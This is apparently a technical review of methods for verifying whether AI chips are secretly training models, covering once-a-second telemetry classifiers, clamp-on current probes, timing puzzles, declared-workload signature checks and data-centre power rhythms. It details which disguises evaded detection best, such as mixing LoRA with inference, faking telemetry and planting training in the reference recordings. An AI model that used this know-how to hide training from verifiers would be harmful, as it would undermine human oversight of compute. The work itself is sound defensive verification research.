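Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current to a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 25 non-AI workloads as well as training and inference with 17 language models. Their classifier first separated AI work from other computing, then training from inference. It put 97 percent of recordings in the correct class (non-AI, training or inference), even though each test used language models that were absent from the data used to build it. This is stronger evidence than a test on new runs of familiar models, although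 all of it comes from one chip.

### Which workloads are easy to confuse

Training and mining should be among the easier pairs to tell apart when nobody is disguising the workload. Mining has a steady load and almost no traffic between chips, while training has a load that repeats in a cycle and heavy traffic between chips. Mining on AI chips would also be odd, since Gangwal and colleagues note that miners who pay for their own electricity generally need specialised hardware to make a profit.

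Simulations are harder to separate from training because they too can alternate between computing and exchanging data. They can also cause large changes in power. *The challenge of disproportionate importance of temporal features*, which uses a year of data from Summit, describes rare, abrupt swings of several megawatts. A verifier who treated every large swing as a sign of training would probably raise false alarms at scientific computing centres.

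Heavy inference is probably the hardest of the three to distinguish from training. Prefill resembles a forward pass, and a long queue of requests removes the daily pattern that would otherwise reveal inference. Training still differs in its backward pass and optimizer update, but a verifier needs measurements detailed enough to detect them.

Copos and Peisert's classifier often failed to separate programs with flat loads, and it might well have confused some of them with mining. That mistake would be harmless under an agreement that limits only training, because both are allowed. Confusing inference with training is much more serious, since a large AI company does a great deal of both.

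## Recognising training from chip measurements

Two experiments from 2026 tried to distinguish training from inference on AI chips, and both included attempts to disguise training. In June, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari published *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which uses readings that the chip reports about itself. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp published results from a probe clamped around a chip's power cable. The chip's own readings are easy to collect, but an operator may be able to fake them. It is harder to fake the probe's measurements, but the probe is also harder to install.

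### Telemetry once a second

Nvidia's NVML software library provides readings from the company's chips. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of them: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and how fast data enters and leaves the chip over its link to the host computer. Collecting these readings doesn't measurably slow the workload, and none of them exposes the code, the weights or the data.

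The experiments included 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics chip with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 GB. Some runs used up to eight chips in one machine. In 421 runs, the workload was disguised training. The experiments took about 117 chip-hours, or five minutes per run, whereas a large training run lasts weeks.

Their software cut each recording into 30-second windows, starting every 15 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each window. A random forest of 400 trees then classified the window. To test the classifier, they split the runs into five groups, built it from four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. All windows from one run stayed in the same group.

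This test produced the 98.2 percent accuracy mentioned earlier, with a detection rate of 98.9 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent. Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as a baseline for undisguised work. But the figures come from 1,396 runs, and only 983 of all the runs were undisguised, so at least 413 of the 1,396 must have been disguised. The classifier had learned from examples of the same disguises, which made the test easier than one with new disguises.

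The 3.06 percent false-alarm rate is per window. A chip that does permitted work all day produces 5,760 windows, so it would trigger about 176 false alarms. The errors probably cluster in a few workloads that resemble training. If so, some chips would trigger far more false alarms than that, and most would trigger very few.

### What the features capture

A snapshot of how a chip is working isn't enough to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 chip and worked out the arithmetic intensity of each, which is the number of calculations the chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. In 101 of the set-ups, or 35 percent, the arithmetic intensity fell within the range for training. Some of the prefill set-ups matched training almost exactly.

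The classifier therefore also needs to know how the readings change over time. Of the 166 features, 117 are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each reading within the window. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a reading resembles itself a few seconds later:

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − m)(xₜ₊ₖ − m) / Σ (xₜ − m)²

Here xₜ is the reading at second t, m is the average over the window, and k is the delay in seconds. Suppose power alternates between 600 and 400 watts, changing every second. Readings one second apart are on opposite sides of the average, so r(1) is close to −1. Readings two seconds apart are the same, so r(2) is close to +1. A program that repeats a loop tends to produce a pattern like this, while requests that arrive at random do not.

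Other features measure whether power and memory use rise and fall together, how much energy the chip has used, how soon memory use levels off, and how much of the time the chip is idle.

The version meant for actual use has one random forest to separate AI work from other computing and another to separate training from inference. The second forest doesn't use absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, because it might then learn only that certain models on certain chips draw 500 watts, which wouldn't help with a new model.

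Readings taken once a second can't properly capture a pattern that repeats faster than once every two seconds. A training cycle often takes about a second or less, so the telemetry can't show an optimizer update as a separate event. The classifier must be relying on slower changes, averages, and the uneven traces that fast cycles leave in the readings.

### Leave-one-out testing

Testing a classifier on randomly held-out runs shows how well it handles runs like those it was built from. A verifier will also meet new programs, new chips and new disguises. Leave-one-out testing imitates this by building the classifier without any examples of one category, then testing it on that category. The researchers repeat this for each category in turn.

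| Category left out | Result |
|---|---|
| One undisguised workload | 97.6% accuracy on average |
| One chip model | 100% accuracy for eight models, at least 99.4% for the B200 |
| One kind of disguise, where the operator did not know the classifier | 95.2% detection on average |
| One kind of disguise, including those where the operator knew the classifier | 92.2% detection on average |

The result for new chips is encouraging, although the classifier probably had examples of many of the same programs running on other chips. A verifier would also need recordings from several kinds of chip. A classifier built from a single data-centre chip model was over 90 percent accurate on the other data-centre models, but one built from a single consumer model was often less than 50 percent accurate on data-centre models.

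### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 ways to disguise training, over five rounds. In each round they devised disguises to beat the current classifier, then rebuilt the classifier using examples of those disguises. The disguises included changing how hard the chip works, using less memory, imitating other work, mixing training with inference, and spreading training over several chips.

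A classifier built only from undisguised work did badly against many of these disguises. It missed one completely and caught others every time. Once it had examples of each disguise, it detected them all, so the main difficulty is detecting a disguise the verifier hasn't seen before.

The 95.2 percent average gives equal weight to 18 kinds of disguise. But an operator would try several and keep the one that best avoided detection, and the classifier detected the hardest of the 18 only 59 percent of the time.

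Disguises worked much less well on machines with several chips, where the classifier detected each of the four kinds at least 99.6 percent of the time. This matters more than the single-chip results because large-scale training needs many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the result partly to the distinctive traffic between the chips. None of their nine readings measures that traffic directly, so the classifier must have picked up its effects on readings such as power and utilisation. They tested only single machines, and training across thousands of chips might look different.

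In the last round, the operator could study the inner workings of the classifier. Average detection was 87 percent for one kind of disguise and 43 percent for the other. The operator had designed the disguises against the previous version of the classifier, which in the worst case detected only 6 percent of the training. The averages come from a newer version, rebuilt with examples of other disguises from the same round. They may be too optimistic, because an operator who knew the version in use might evade detection much more often.

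Rahman and Tajdari call whitebox evasion, in which the operator can inspect the classifier, a disaster scenario comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. A LessWrong post, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, argues that it is the normal case, because states that don't trust each other would insist on inspecting the classifier before agreeing to it. That seems right for a treaty between rivals, though a cloud company could keep its classifier private. The post suggests publishing the method but keeping the timing of measurements secret. This would help against an operator that disguises its work only when it expects a check, but much less against one that always does.

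A long training run gives the verifier many chances to detect it. If a classifier flags 43 percent of the windows from a disguised run and 3 percent of those from permitted work, the difference will soon be obvious, provided the misses are scattered. But a disguise might work consistently for a particular model on a particular chip, and then recording for longer won't help.

### Whether the telemetry is genuine

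All these results assume that the operator can't switch off the telemetry, alter it or replace it with a recording of something else. An operator in control of an ordinary computer can do these things. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for three protections: a tamper-resistant way to read the values from the chip, a digital signature on the data sent to the verifier, and a check that the monitoring software is genuine.

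Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, the funding page for Rahman's follow-up project, is more explicit about the weakness. It says that flaws in Nvidia's software, or the operating system itself, could let an operator insert false readings. Rahman plans to surround six graphics cards with a thermal camera, microphones, temperature and magnetic sensors, and a current probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used.

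A meter at the wall socket already offers a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer and compared the power the graphics chip reported with the power the computer drew from the wall. For undisguised work, the two rose together almost watt for watt, with a typical error of 38 watts. Some disguises also kept the computer's main processor busy. This raised the power used outside the graphics chip from about 70 or 80 watts to around 200, an increase that showed up on the meter but not in the chip's telemetry.

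The meter can't check the other eight readings, and a false power figure within its margin of error would go unnoticed.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the chip's own reports altogether. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wound wire, around the cable that supplies power to an H200. The cable's changing magnetic field produces a small voltage in the coil:

V = M × dI/dt

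I is the current, t is time and M depends on the coil. Electronics in the probe turn this voltage back into a record of the current. Nobody has to cut the cable or run software on the computer.

A steady current produces no voltage in the probe, so the probe can't measure average power or total energy. It responds to changes in current between 34 Hz and 30 MHz. Training repeats its cycle much more slowly than 34 times a second, but the strength of the fast fluctuations varies over the cycle. The software calculates that strength every two milliseconds, and the results show the training cycle.

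Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the 17 language models, which had between 4 and 21 billion weights, doing inference and three kinds of training. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights of an existing model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adjusts only a small set of added weights. Gradient accumulation processes several batches before each optimizer update. They recorded each model ten times on each task, for a total of 170 recordings of inference and 510 of training. They also recorded each of the 25 non-AI workloads ten times, which added 250 recordings.

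The classifier was 97 percent accurate on unfamiliar language models, whereas calling everything training would have been 55 percent accurate. Accuracy was still 95 percent at about 38,000 readings a second, 1/256 of the original sampling rate. Nearly all of the useful signal was below 20,000 Hz, so a verifier might be able to use much cheaper equipment.

The set-up was favourable in one respect, because every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. For three models, the researchers shortened gradient accumulation so that a full cycle would fit into five seconds. If a real training run took longer than five seconds between updates, some five-second recordings would contain no update.

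### Why the optimizer update stands out

Forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. For most of the models, a batch held 8 sequences of 512 tokens, or 4,096 tokens in total. Each weight that the chip fetches from memory in the forward pass can therefore be used for thousands of tokens, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic per fetch.

Unlike inference, training includes an optimizer update, in which the chip fetches every weight it is training, along with its gradient and often some running averages from earlier updates. It does only a few calculations with these numbers before writing the new values back to memory. The arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting, so the current varies less and a larger share of its variation is at low frequencies. On a graph of the signal's strength, the update appears as a brief, deep dip.

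This explanation also points to a gap in the experiment, which recorded inference only during prefill. Memory speed limits the chip during decode, much as it does during an optimizer update, so training could be easier to separate from prefill alone than from the mix of prefill and decode that a working AI service produces. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since refitted the classifier on new recordings that include decode.

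### Detecting disguises with the probe

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded four kinds of disguise, with ten recordings of each for all 17 models. They tested one classifier built only from undisguised work and another that also had examples of the three disguises not being tested.

| Kind of disguise | Detection, no examples of disguises | Detection, examples of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Rescheduling the update | 100% | 100% |
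| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing full fine-tuning with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

The ranges show how much the average might change with a different selection of language models. When the classifier had examples of all four disguises but none from the language model under test, it detected the hardest disguise 86 to 100 percent of the time. A new disguise evidently reduced detection more than a new language model did.

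LoRA is hard to detect because it changes few weights, so the update is very short. The classifier calculates its features over the whole five seconds, and a brief event barely affects them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the dip itself. Its depth is

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the signal) / (median of the signal)

If the signal usually has a strength of 100 and drops to 32, the dip's depth is 0.68, which is about typical for the mixed LoRA recordings. An idle chip can also produce a deep dip, but its remaining signal is mostly at high frequencies. The rule therefore flags a dip only if more than half of the signal's power during the dip is below 10,000 Hz.

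With this rule, detection of the hardest disguise rose to at least 98 percent. But Gargiulo and Kulp had designed the rule to catch that disguise, so the figure doesn't show how well they would catch one they hadn't anticipated. They also set the threshold so that the rule added no false alarms on their undisguised recordings. When they set it on some recordings and tested it on others, false alarms rose by 2.5 percentage points for the classifier given examples of other disguises.

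In the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures, the disguises cut the number of training tokens processed per second by 28 to 69 percent compared with full fine-tuning. Work that would normally take three months would take about four to ten. The hardest disguise to detect slowed training by 34 to 69 percent. Because it uses LoRA, which changes only a small set of weights, it also limits what the operator can teach the model. An operator adapting an existing model might accept these drawbacks more readily than one training a new model from scratch.

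### Telemetry compared with an external probe

| | Telemetry | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Nine readings, once a second | One signal, about ten million times a second |
| Source | The chip's own reports | The verifier's instrument |
| Access | Software on the operator's computer, with protection against tampering | Physical access to the chip's power cable |
| Hardware tested | Nine chip models, up to eight chips together | One H200 |
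| Can show a single optimizer update | No | Yes |

The published results don't establish which sensor is more accurate. Gargiulo and Kulp write that the telemetry classifier averaged 98.2 percent when tested on new disguises, including those built with knowledge of the classifier. The correct figure for that test is 92.2 percent, and the 98.2 percent comes from the random split, in which the classifier was trained on examples of the disguises.

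They also compare their 48 to 88 percent for mixed LoRA with the telemetry study's 43 percent. That study's operator had studied a version of the classifier and designed the disguise around it. The probe experiment had no such operator, so its test was easier.

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe's speed allows detection from much shorter recordings. But telemetry also worked with short recordings in the main test, where Rahman and Tajdari got 98.15 percent accuracy with five-second windows. The probe's clearer advantage is that it can show individual updates, which made the added rule possible.

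The probe also removes the easiest way to cheat, which is to fake telemetry while the chip keeps training at full speed. To change the current in a power cable, the operator has to change what the chip does, which slows it down. The verifier still has to protect the probe and its data from tampering, which Gargiulo and Kulp expect would probably require inspectors on site continuously. Watching every chip in a large data centre this way would take thousands of probes. At two bytes per reading, each probe would produce about 20 megabytes a second at the full sampling rate, and less than a tenth of a megabyte a second at the lowest rate they tried.

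Operators may also object that a fast probe reveals too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. Telemetry sampled once a second is much less intrusive.

### When neither the computer nor the chip can be trusted

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers a verifier that has no probe and can't trust anything the computer or chip reports. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle containing fresh random numbers, checks the answer and measures how long it took. Other work on the chip competes for the same resources and delays the answer.

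They tried three puzzles that keep the chip busy. The first requires guessing many inputs to a hash function, as in cryptocurrency mining. The second is a chain of calculations that the chip has to do in order, and the third is multiplying large matrices, which uses the same circuits as most AI work. Language models running on the same chip slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more. The time taken to solve a guessing puzzle depends on luck, so the verifier has to average over many of them.

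A fourth test checks what is in the chip's memory. The verifier fills a large part of the memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that needs that data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch it over a slower link. In an experiment on an H100 with 60 GB of random data, this added a delay of more than 350 milliseconds. A language model with 72 billion weights was too big to share the memory with the verifier's data, so the delay revealed its presence.

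None of these tests distinguishes training from inference. In the experiments, the competing work was language models answering prompts, and Monfared and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. The memory test mainly limits what the chip can do, because an operator that keeps the verifier's data in place has less memory for other work, permitted or not. It barely slowed the language models that fit in the remaining memory, whereas the puzzles that ran continuously used extra power and, in most cases, noticeably slowed inference.

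The verifier also needs to know which chip produced the response. Monfared and colleagues propose checking tiny rounding differences in the calculations, but these identify only the chip's model, so another chip of the same model could produce the response instead.

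## Checking a chip against its declared work

A verifier can check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Any other work sets off an alarm, whether it is hidden training or a climate simulation the operator forgot to declare. A classifier that looks for training, by contrast, has to recognize it under every disguise an operator might invent.

### Two ways to use physical signals

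Scher and Thiergart distinguish two approaches. In the default one, a verifier runs examples of permitted and prohibited work on its own chips, builds a classifier from the readings and applies it to another country's chips. Those chips may have a different design and run different software, so a classifier that worked well on the verifier's chips may fail on them. The operator could also evade the classifier by making training look like any kind of permitted work. Suppose training keeps a chip 40 percent busy and inference 20 percent. Slowing training to match inference would double the time it takes, which a determined government might accept.

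In the second approach, inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code. They confirm that the chips are running a permitted workload, such as a particular language model answering prompts, and record the chips' power draw or other signals. The verifier later checks new signals against these recordings without seeing the code. If the signals stop matching, or the operator introduces a new kind of work, the inspectors look at the code again. A cheater has to make training look like one specific workload, which is much harder than making it look like anything other than training.

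Scher and Thiergart expect the signals to depend little on the data. Inspectors could therefore record the signals while a model answers questions about sport, without ever seeing its work on national security. They would still see valuable code, so they might have to live on site and have limited contact with their own country.

Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the verifier records the declared workloads on its own, similar chips. This raises the problem of carrying signatures from one machine to another, and someone could have built hidden behaviour into the chips. Baker and colleagues also worry that an operator might finish the declared work in fewer chip-hours without changing its signature, and use the time saved for something else.

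A declaration makes even a simple energy meter more useful. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the most work an operator can hide is

hidden operations = (most energy the declared work could need − energy it really used) / energy per hidden operation

If the declared work could plausibly need anything from 70 to 100 kWh, an operator who does it with 70 can use the other 30 for hidden work. The range is wide because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, a verifier with a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared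 work. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 percent.

Scher and Thiergart left several questions about recorded signatures open. Signatures might drift over time, or there might be too many alarms for inspectors to follow up. It was also unclear how finely to define a workload, for example whether the same model needs separate signatures on 16 chips and on 128, and whether a signature would be specific enough to exclude other work. In November 2026, Kimpson published a test of the idea using signals from outside the chip and called the method a signature check. Kimpson had found no earlier test of this kind.

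### How the isolation forest works

Using the same kind of clamp-on probe as Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in an H200's power cable at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle. Other recordings covered ordinary training, non-AI work and five kinds of disguised training. In two of these disguises, training shared the chip with declared inference, either taking turns with it or running alongside it.

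Software cut the current into five-second windows and calculated 25 features of each, none of which depends on the overall strength of the signal. An isolation forest then scored how unusual each window was. To build one of the forest's 500 trees, the software takes a random sample of windows from the declared work, picks a feature at random, and splits the sample at a random value between the lowest and the highest. It keeps splitting each part the same way. Suppose one window has a value of 9 on some feature and all the others are between 1 and 2. A random split between 1 and 9 has a seven in eight chance of separating the odd window at once, whereas any other window takes many more splits to isolate.

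The score is

s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits that it takes to isolate the window, and c is the average expected for a sample of that size. For the software's default sample of 256 windows, c is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only 5 scores about 0.71. The forest learns only from declared work, so the verifier needs no examples of training to build it.

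Kimpson used a second set of recordings, also of declared work, to set the threshold. It was 0.629, the score that 5 percent of the windows in these recordings exceeded. These recordings and the ones used to build the forest together make up the reference. In continuous monitoring, a new window starts every second, and an alarm begins when three out of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

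### What the check detected

The check flagged every window of training that ran alongside inference, and at least 99.9 percent of windows for each of the other four disguises. Kimpson measured these rates on recordings from the development stage, so choices made during that stage may have raised them slightly.

The test of continuous monitoring used recordings from a later day. It included 188 complete episodes, each lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in which training alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected all of them. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. The test did not include training that ran at the same time as inference.

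The monitor raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work that day, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent only about 28 minutes on decode and none on prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but in so short a time that is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each chip. Inspectors could not investigate that many at a busy data centre, so we still don't know whether the alarm rate would be manageable.

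Decode was fairly stable. Across five recordings on four different days, the check flagged only the first window of each recording, or 5 of 850 windows. Idle varied more. The check flagged 0.1 percent of idle windows on one day and 9 percent on the next.

A reference from a single day did much worse. Kimpson built small references from ten windows of one decode recording, and on average they flagged 29 percent of decode from other days. They also flagged 11 percent of the rest of the same recording, so some of the false flags came from having so few windows. Recording on several days seems necessary, but the experiment doesn't show how many days are enough.

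The forest handled decode, prefill and idle together, so a verifier can use one detector for all three. The reference must include recordings of each, because the check flagged every prefill window when Kimpson left prefill out. The experiment did not vary the size of the model or the number of chips, so Scher and Thiergart's example of 16 and 128 chips remains untested.

The signature narrowly separated declared work from everything else. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and other work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The disguised run that was hardest to detect had a lowest score of 0.658. The threshold was 0.629, but could have been as high as 0.641 with different calibration recordings. The gap may be narrow partly because of the method, since a window more extreme than anything in the reference ends up in the same outer branches as the reference's own oddest windows and can't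 score much higher than they do.

Kimpson also built a classifier on the same chip, using examples of training and of the disguises not being tested. Like the signature check, it caught all 188 episodes, and its weakest result on any disguised run was 76 percent. It raised three alarms during the 28 minutes of decode and the signature check raised none, a difference that could be chance. The main advantage of the signature check is therefore that it needs no examples of training, since the experiment did not show it to be much more accurate than a classifier built on the chip being monitored.

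### Loud and silent failures

An inspector may forget to record one of an honest operator's declared workloads, which leaves the reference incomplete. A dishonest operator may secretly run training while the inspectors record. Kimpson tested both problems and divided the resulting failures into loud ones, where the check raises an alarm on declared work, and silent ones, where it misses training.

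| Work used to build the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Training alongside inference flagged | Declared idle on the test day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 100% | One alarm |
| Decode | Decode | 100% | In alarm 99.97% of the time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0% | No alarms |

In the second row, the forest was trained without recordings of idle chips, so it flags them as suspicious. The constant alarms make the monitor useless, but they also make the problem obvious. In the last row, idle chips again get high scores, but their recordings are now among those used to set the threshold. They push it up to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

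The working monitor flagged 100 percent of ordinary training, and the blind one flagged 0.17 percent. But the working monitor had raised one false alarm and the blind one none, so a verifier who judged them only by false alarms would have preferred the blind one. The verifier therefore needs to test a monitor on a known training run that it ought to flag, called a positive control, even though building the check requires no examples of training.

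Training hidden in the reference can cause a subtler failure. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of the calibration windows exceed, so once training makes up about 5 percent of them, the threshold rises to the level of training's scores. Adding 18 training windows to the 340 calibration windows reduced detection of the hardest disguised run to zero. Ordinary training scored higher and still set off the monitor more than 99 percent of the time, so a control run of ordinary training would not have revealed the failure. The control has to resemble the disguise that the verifier is worried about, so the verifier still has to anticipate disguises to some extent.

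If the recordings used to build the forest include AI training, the forest learns to treat training as normal. When training made up 7 percent of the windows in those recordings, the check flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run. It still flagged all of a LoRA run, so a control that uses one kind of training may not show whether the check can detect another.

### Published classifiers on new recordings

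The default approach depends on a classifier built from one set of recordings also working on another. Kimpson tested this by rebuilding two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings, one with examples of disguised training and one without. The table shows how much of the new data each classifier labelled as training.

| New recordings | Built without disguises | Built with disguises |
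|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Declared decode | 0% | 0% |
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training alongside inference, hardest run | 0% | 100% |
| Training alongside inference, two other runs | 100% | 100% |

Both classifiers handled decode correctly, although Gargiulo and Kulp had recorded inference only during prefill. Outside decode, a verifier choosing between the classifiers would have had to risk either missing a hidden training run or accusing every operator whose chips were processing prompts. The original data would not have shown which classifier would make which error. The disguises that mixed training with inference contained a lot of prefill labelled as training, which may be why the second classifier flagged prefill so readily.

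These results may be somewhat unfair to the originals. The rebuilt method was about 91 percent accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, compared with their 97 percent, and the two sets of recordings differed in sampling rate and filtering. The new language model was also much smaller than any of theirs. But Kimpson also built a third classifier, following the published design and using fresh recordings from the monitored chip, and it had the same problem. It flagged all the declared prefill but less than 1 percent of the hardest disguised run.

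### How far the result extends

All of Kimpson's AI recordings came from one language model with 168 million weights, running on one chip. A commercial operator might serve dozens of models under constantly changing demand, and the reference would have to include all of those workloads. Hidden training would then have more kinds of permitted work to resemble. The experiment doesn't measure how quickly this would shrink the already narrow margin.

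None of the disguises adapted to the detector, and the set left out LoRA mixed with inference, the hardest case for earlier classifiers. An operator who could study the signature check would probably do better than these results suggest.

Another weakness was that the recorder had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for it to follow, which can show up as false slower ones. These false fluctuations were negligible during training, but when the chip was idle and drew little current, they could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real signal. The threshold depended largely on the idle recordings, so different equipment might have changed it.

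### The reference as a warhead template

Kimpson compares the reference to the template in nuclear warhead verification. When Yan and Glaser reviewed the field in *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015), American-Russian treaties counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles and other delivery vehicles that carry them. A limit on all warheads would require inspectors to examine individual warheads without learning how they are built. One solution is to compare each warhead with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine, using measurements that reveal only whether the two match.

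The comparison proves nothing if the template is fake. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking a random warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, since a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence has good reason to put real warheads on them. Inspectors could take several and check them against each other. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) still treats the template's authenticity as an open question, because fully answering it requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

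Inspectors could make a similar surprise visit to a data centre, where a company with paying customers has to be running its real service. But a chip can serve customers and train a model at the same time, so a recording of a genuine service may still contain training. Comparing recordings from several chips wouldn't help if the operator was also training on all of them. Kimpson suggests that a classifier built elsewhere might screen the recordings for training, although the classifier that caught the hardest-to-detect disguised run also flagged all the honest prefill as training. Inspectors would also have to repeat the process whenever the operator introduced a model with a new signature.

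## Finding training in a data centre's power

A single meter on the cable that feeds a data centre would be much simpler to install and guard than a probe on every chip, but it can't show what any one chip is doing. It also misses the fast changes that those probes pick up. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, notes that a chip can change its power within microseconds, but the power supplies slow the change, so a whole facility takes about 50 milliseconds to respond. The meter can still detect slower rhythms, including the strong one that training on many chips produces.

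### Why training has a rhythm

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rhythm arises in large training runs at Microsoft and OpenAI. During the forward and backward passes, each chip draws close to its maximum rated power. While the chips then exchange gradients, their arithmetic units have little to do, and power can fall almost to its idle level. No chip can start the next iteration until the exchange is complete, so thousands of them slow down and speed up together. The rate at which this cycle repeats is the iteration cadence. Power also drops, less often, when the chips pause to save a copy of the weights.

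Swings that happen at the same moment add up, while swings at unrelated moments mostly cancel. If N chips each swing by s watts, the total swing is roughly

N × s, if they move together

√N × s, if they move independently

If 10,000 chips each vary their power draw by 300 watts, the total swings by 3 megawatts (MW) when they train in step and by about 30 kilowatts when they do unrelated work. Choukse and colleagues report that the total can swing by tens of megawatts within one data centre.

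Most of the swing in power comes from chips waiting for each other. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured training on a single A100 chip, which has no other chips to wait for, and found that its power of about 370 watts varied by only a few watts over the cycle. Engineers can shrink the dip in a large run by letting chips communicate while they compute, but according to Choukse and colleagues, most training still includes a substantial pause at the end of each iteration.

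### Why inference is irregular

Inference has a cycle too, because each decode step produces one more token for every request in the batch. But the software adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so the steps keep changing. In many models each token also passes through only some parts of the network, and the amount of work depends on which parts the current tokens use. These changes and the irregular bursts of prefill spread the fluctuations in power over many frequencies, so no single frequency stands out.

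*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports power measurements from individual chips. In these recordings, power drops repeatedly during training, while inference produces irregular bursts that depend on the workload.

*Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) found the same difference in whole clusters. Prefill on some servers coincided with decode on others, so an inference cluster never drew more than about 80 percent of the power set aside for it. Training servers peak together, so they leave much less unused. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) gives the unused share in the 2024 study as about 3 percent for training and 21 percent for inference. Training power could also swing by as much as 37.5 percent of a cluster's capacity within two seconds, according to a passage quoted in the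 online notes *training vs inference*.

### What measured power looks like

A computer's power draw is weak evidence of whether it is training. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports on a machine with eight H100 chips. Its median power ranged from 4.68 kilowatts for one training workload to 7.92 for a language model with 13 billion weights. A stress test, which does arithmetic only to keep the chips busy, drew 7.97 kilowatts.

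The pattern of power use over time is more distinctive. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the power used by eight machines training a language model with 70 billion weights. It looks like a square wave, alternating between high and low, and it drops on all eight machines at the same time.

The frequency of the drops varies a good deal between runs. For one large production job, Choukse and colleagues found most of the fluctuation between 0.2 and 3 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) works with iterations of one to ten seconds, or 0.1 to 1 Hz. NASPI (2026), a North American group concerned with grid measurements, gives the same range as typical. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that some runs also have faster fluctuations, of 5 to 30 Hz, during the high-power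 part of each cycle. About once a second is therefore a reasonable middle value, but a verifier can't assume that a particular run will match it.

The most detailed public record of a whole facility comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. In July 2025 its engineers noticed swings of 10 to 15 MW on a transmission line soon after another line went out of service, and suspected that the grid had become unstable. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a data centre rated at 100 MW, whose load was already rising and falling before the outage.

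They then looked at about a year of recordings, going back to when the data centre first drew power. In the summer of 2024 its load repeated at 0.7 Hz, which never happened again. The 0.4 Hz cycle behind the swings appeared almost a year later. The most common rate was 0.2 Hz, and each pattern lasted at least several days. The frequency wandered continuously in December 2024 but stayed fixed in 2025.

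These recordings show that a large computing load can have a clear rhythm that utilities can see from outside the building. Mishra and colleagues don't identify what the computers were running, so the rhythm may not have come from training.

### A simulated data centre

Kimpson and colleagues set out to detect training with one power meter that the operator doesn't control. They had no recordings from a facility known to be training, and all the detection rates below come from simulated power.

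The simulations use a model of training from Ko and Zhu (2025), *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Each simulated run repeats at a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. Power is high for 55 to 80 percent of each iteration and then drops by about 30 percent. The length of an iteration varies at random by about 10 percent. Ko and Zhu based these values on published measurements.

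Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in the cadence. Every iteration waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested link slows the whole run. They cite production studies in which such faults cut training speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A 20 percent slowdown would lower a 1 Hz cadence to 0.8 Hz.

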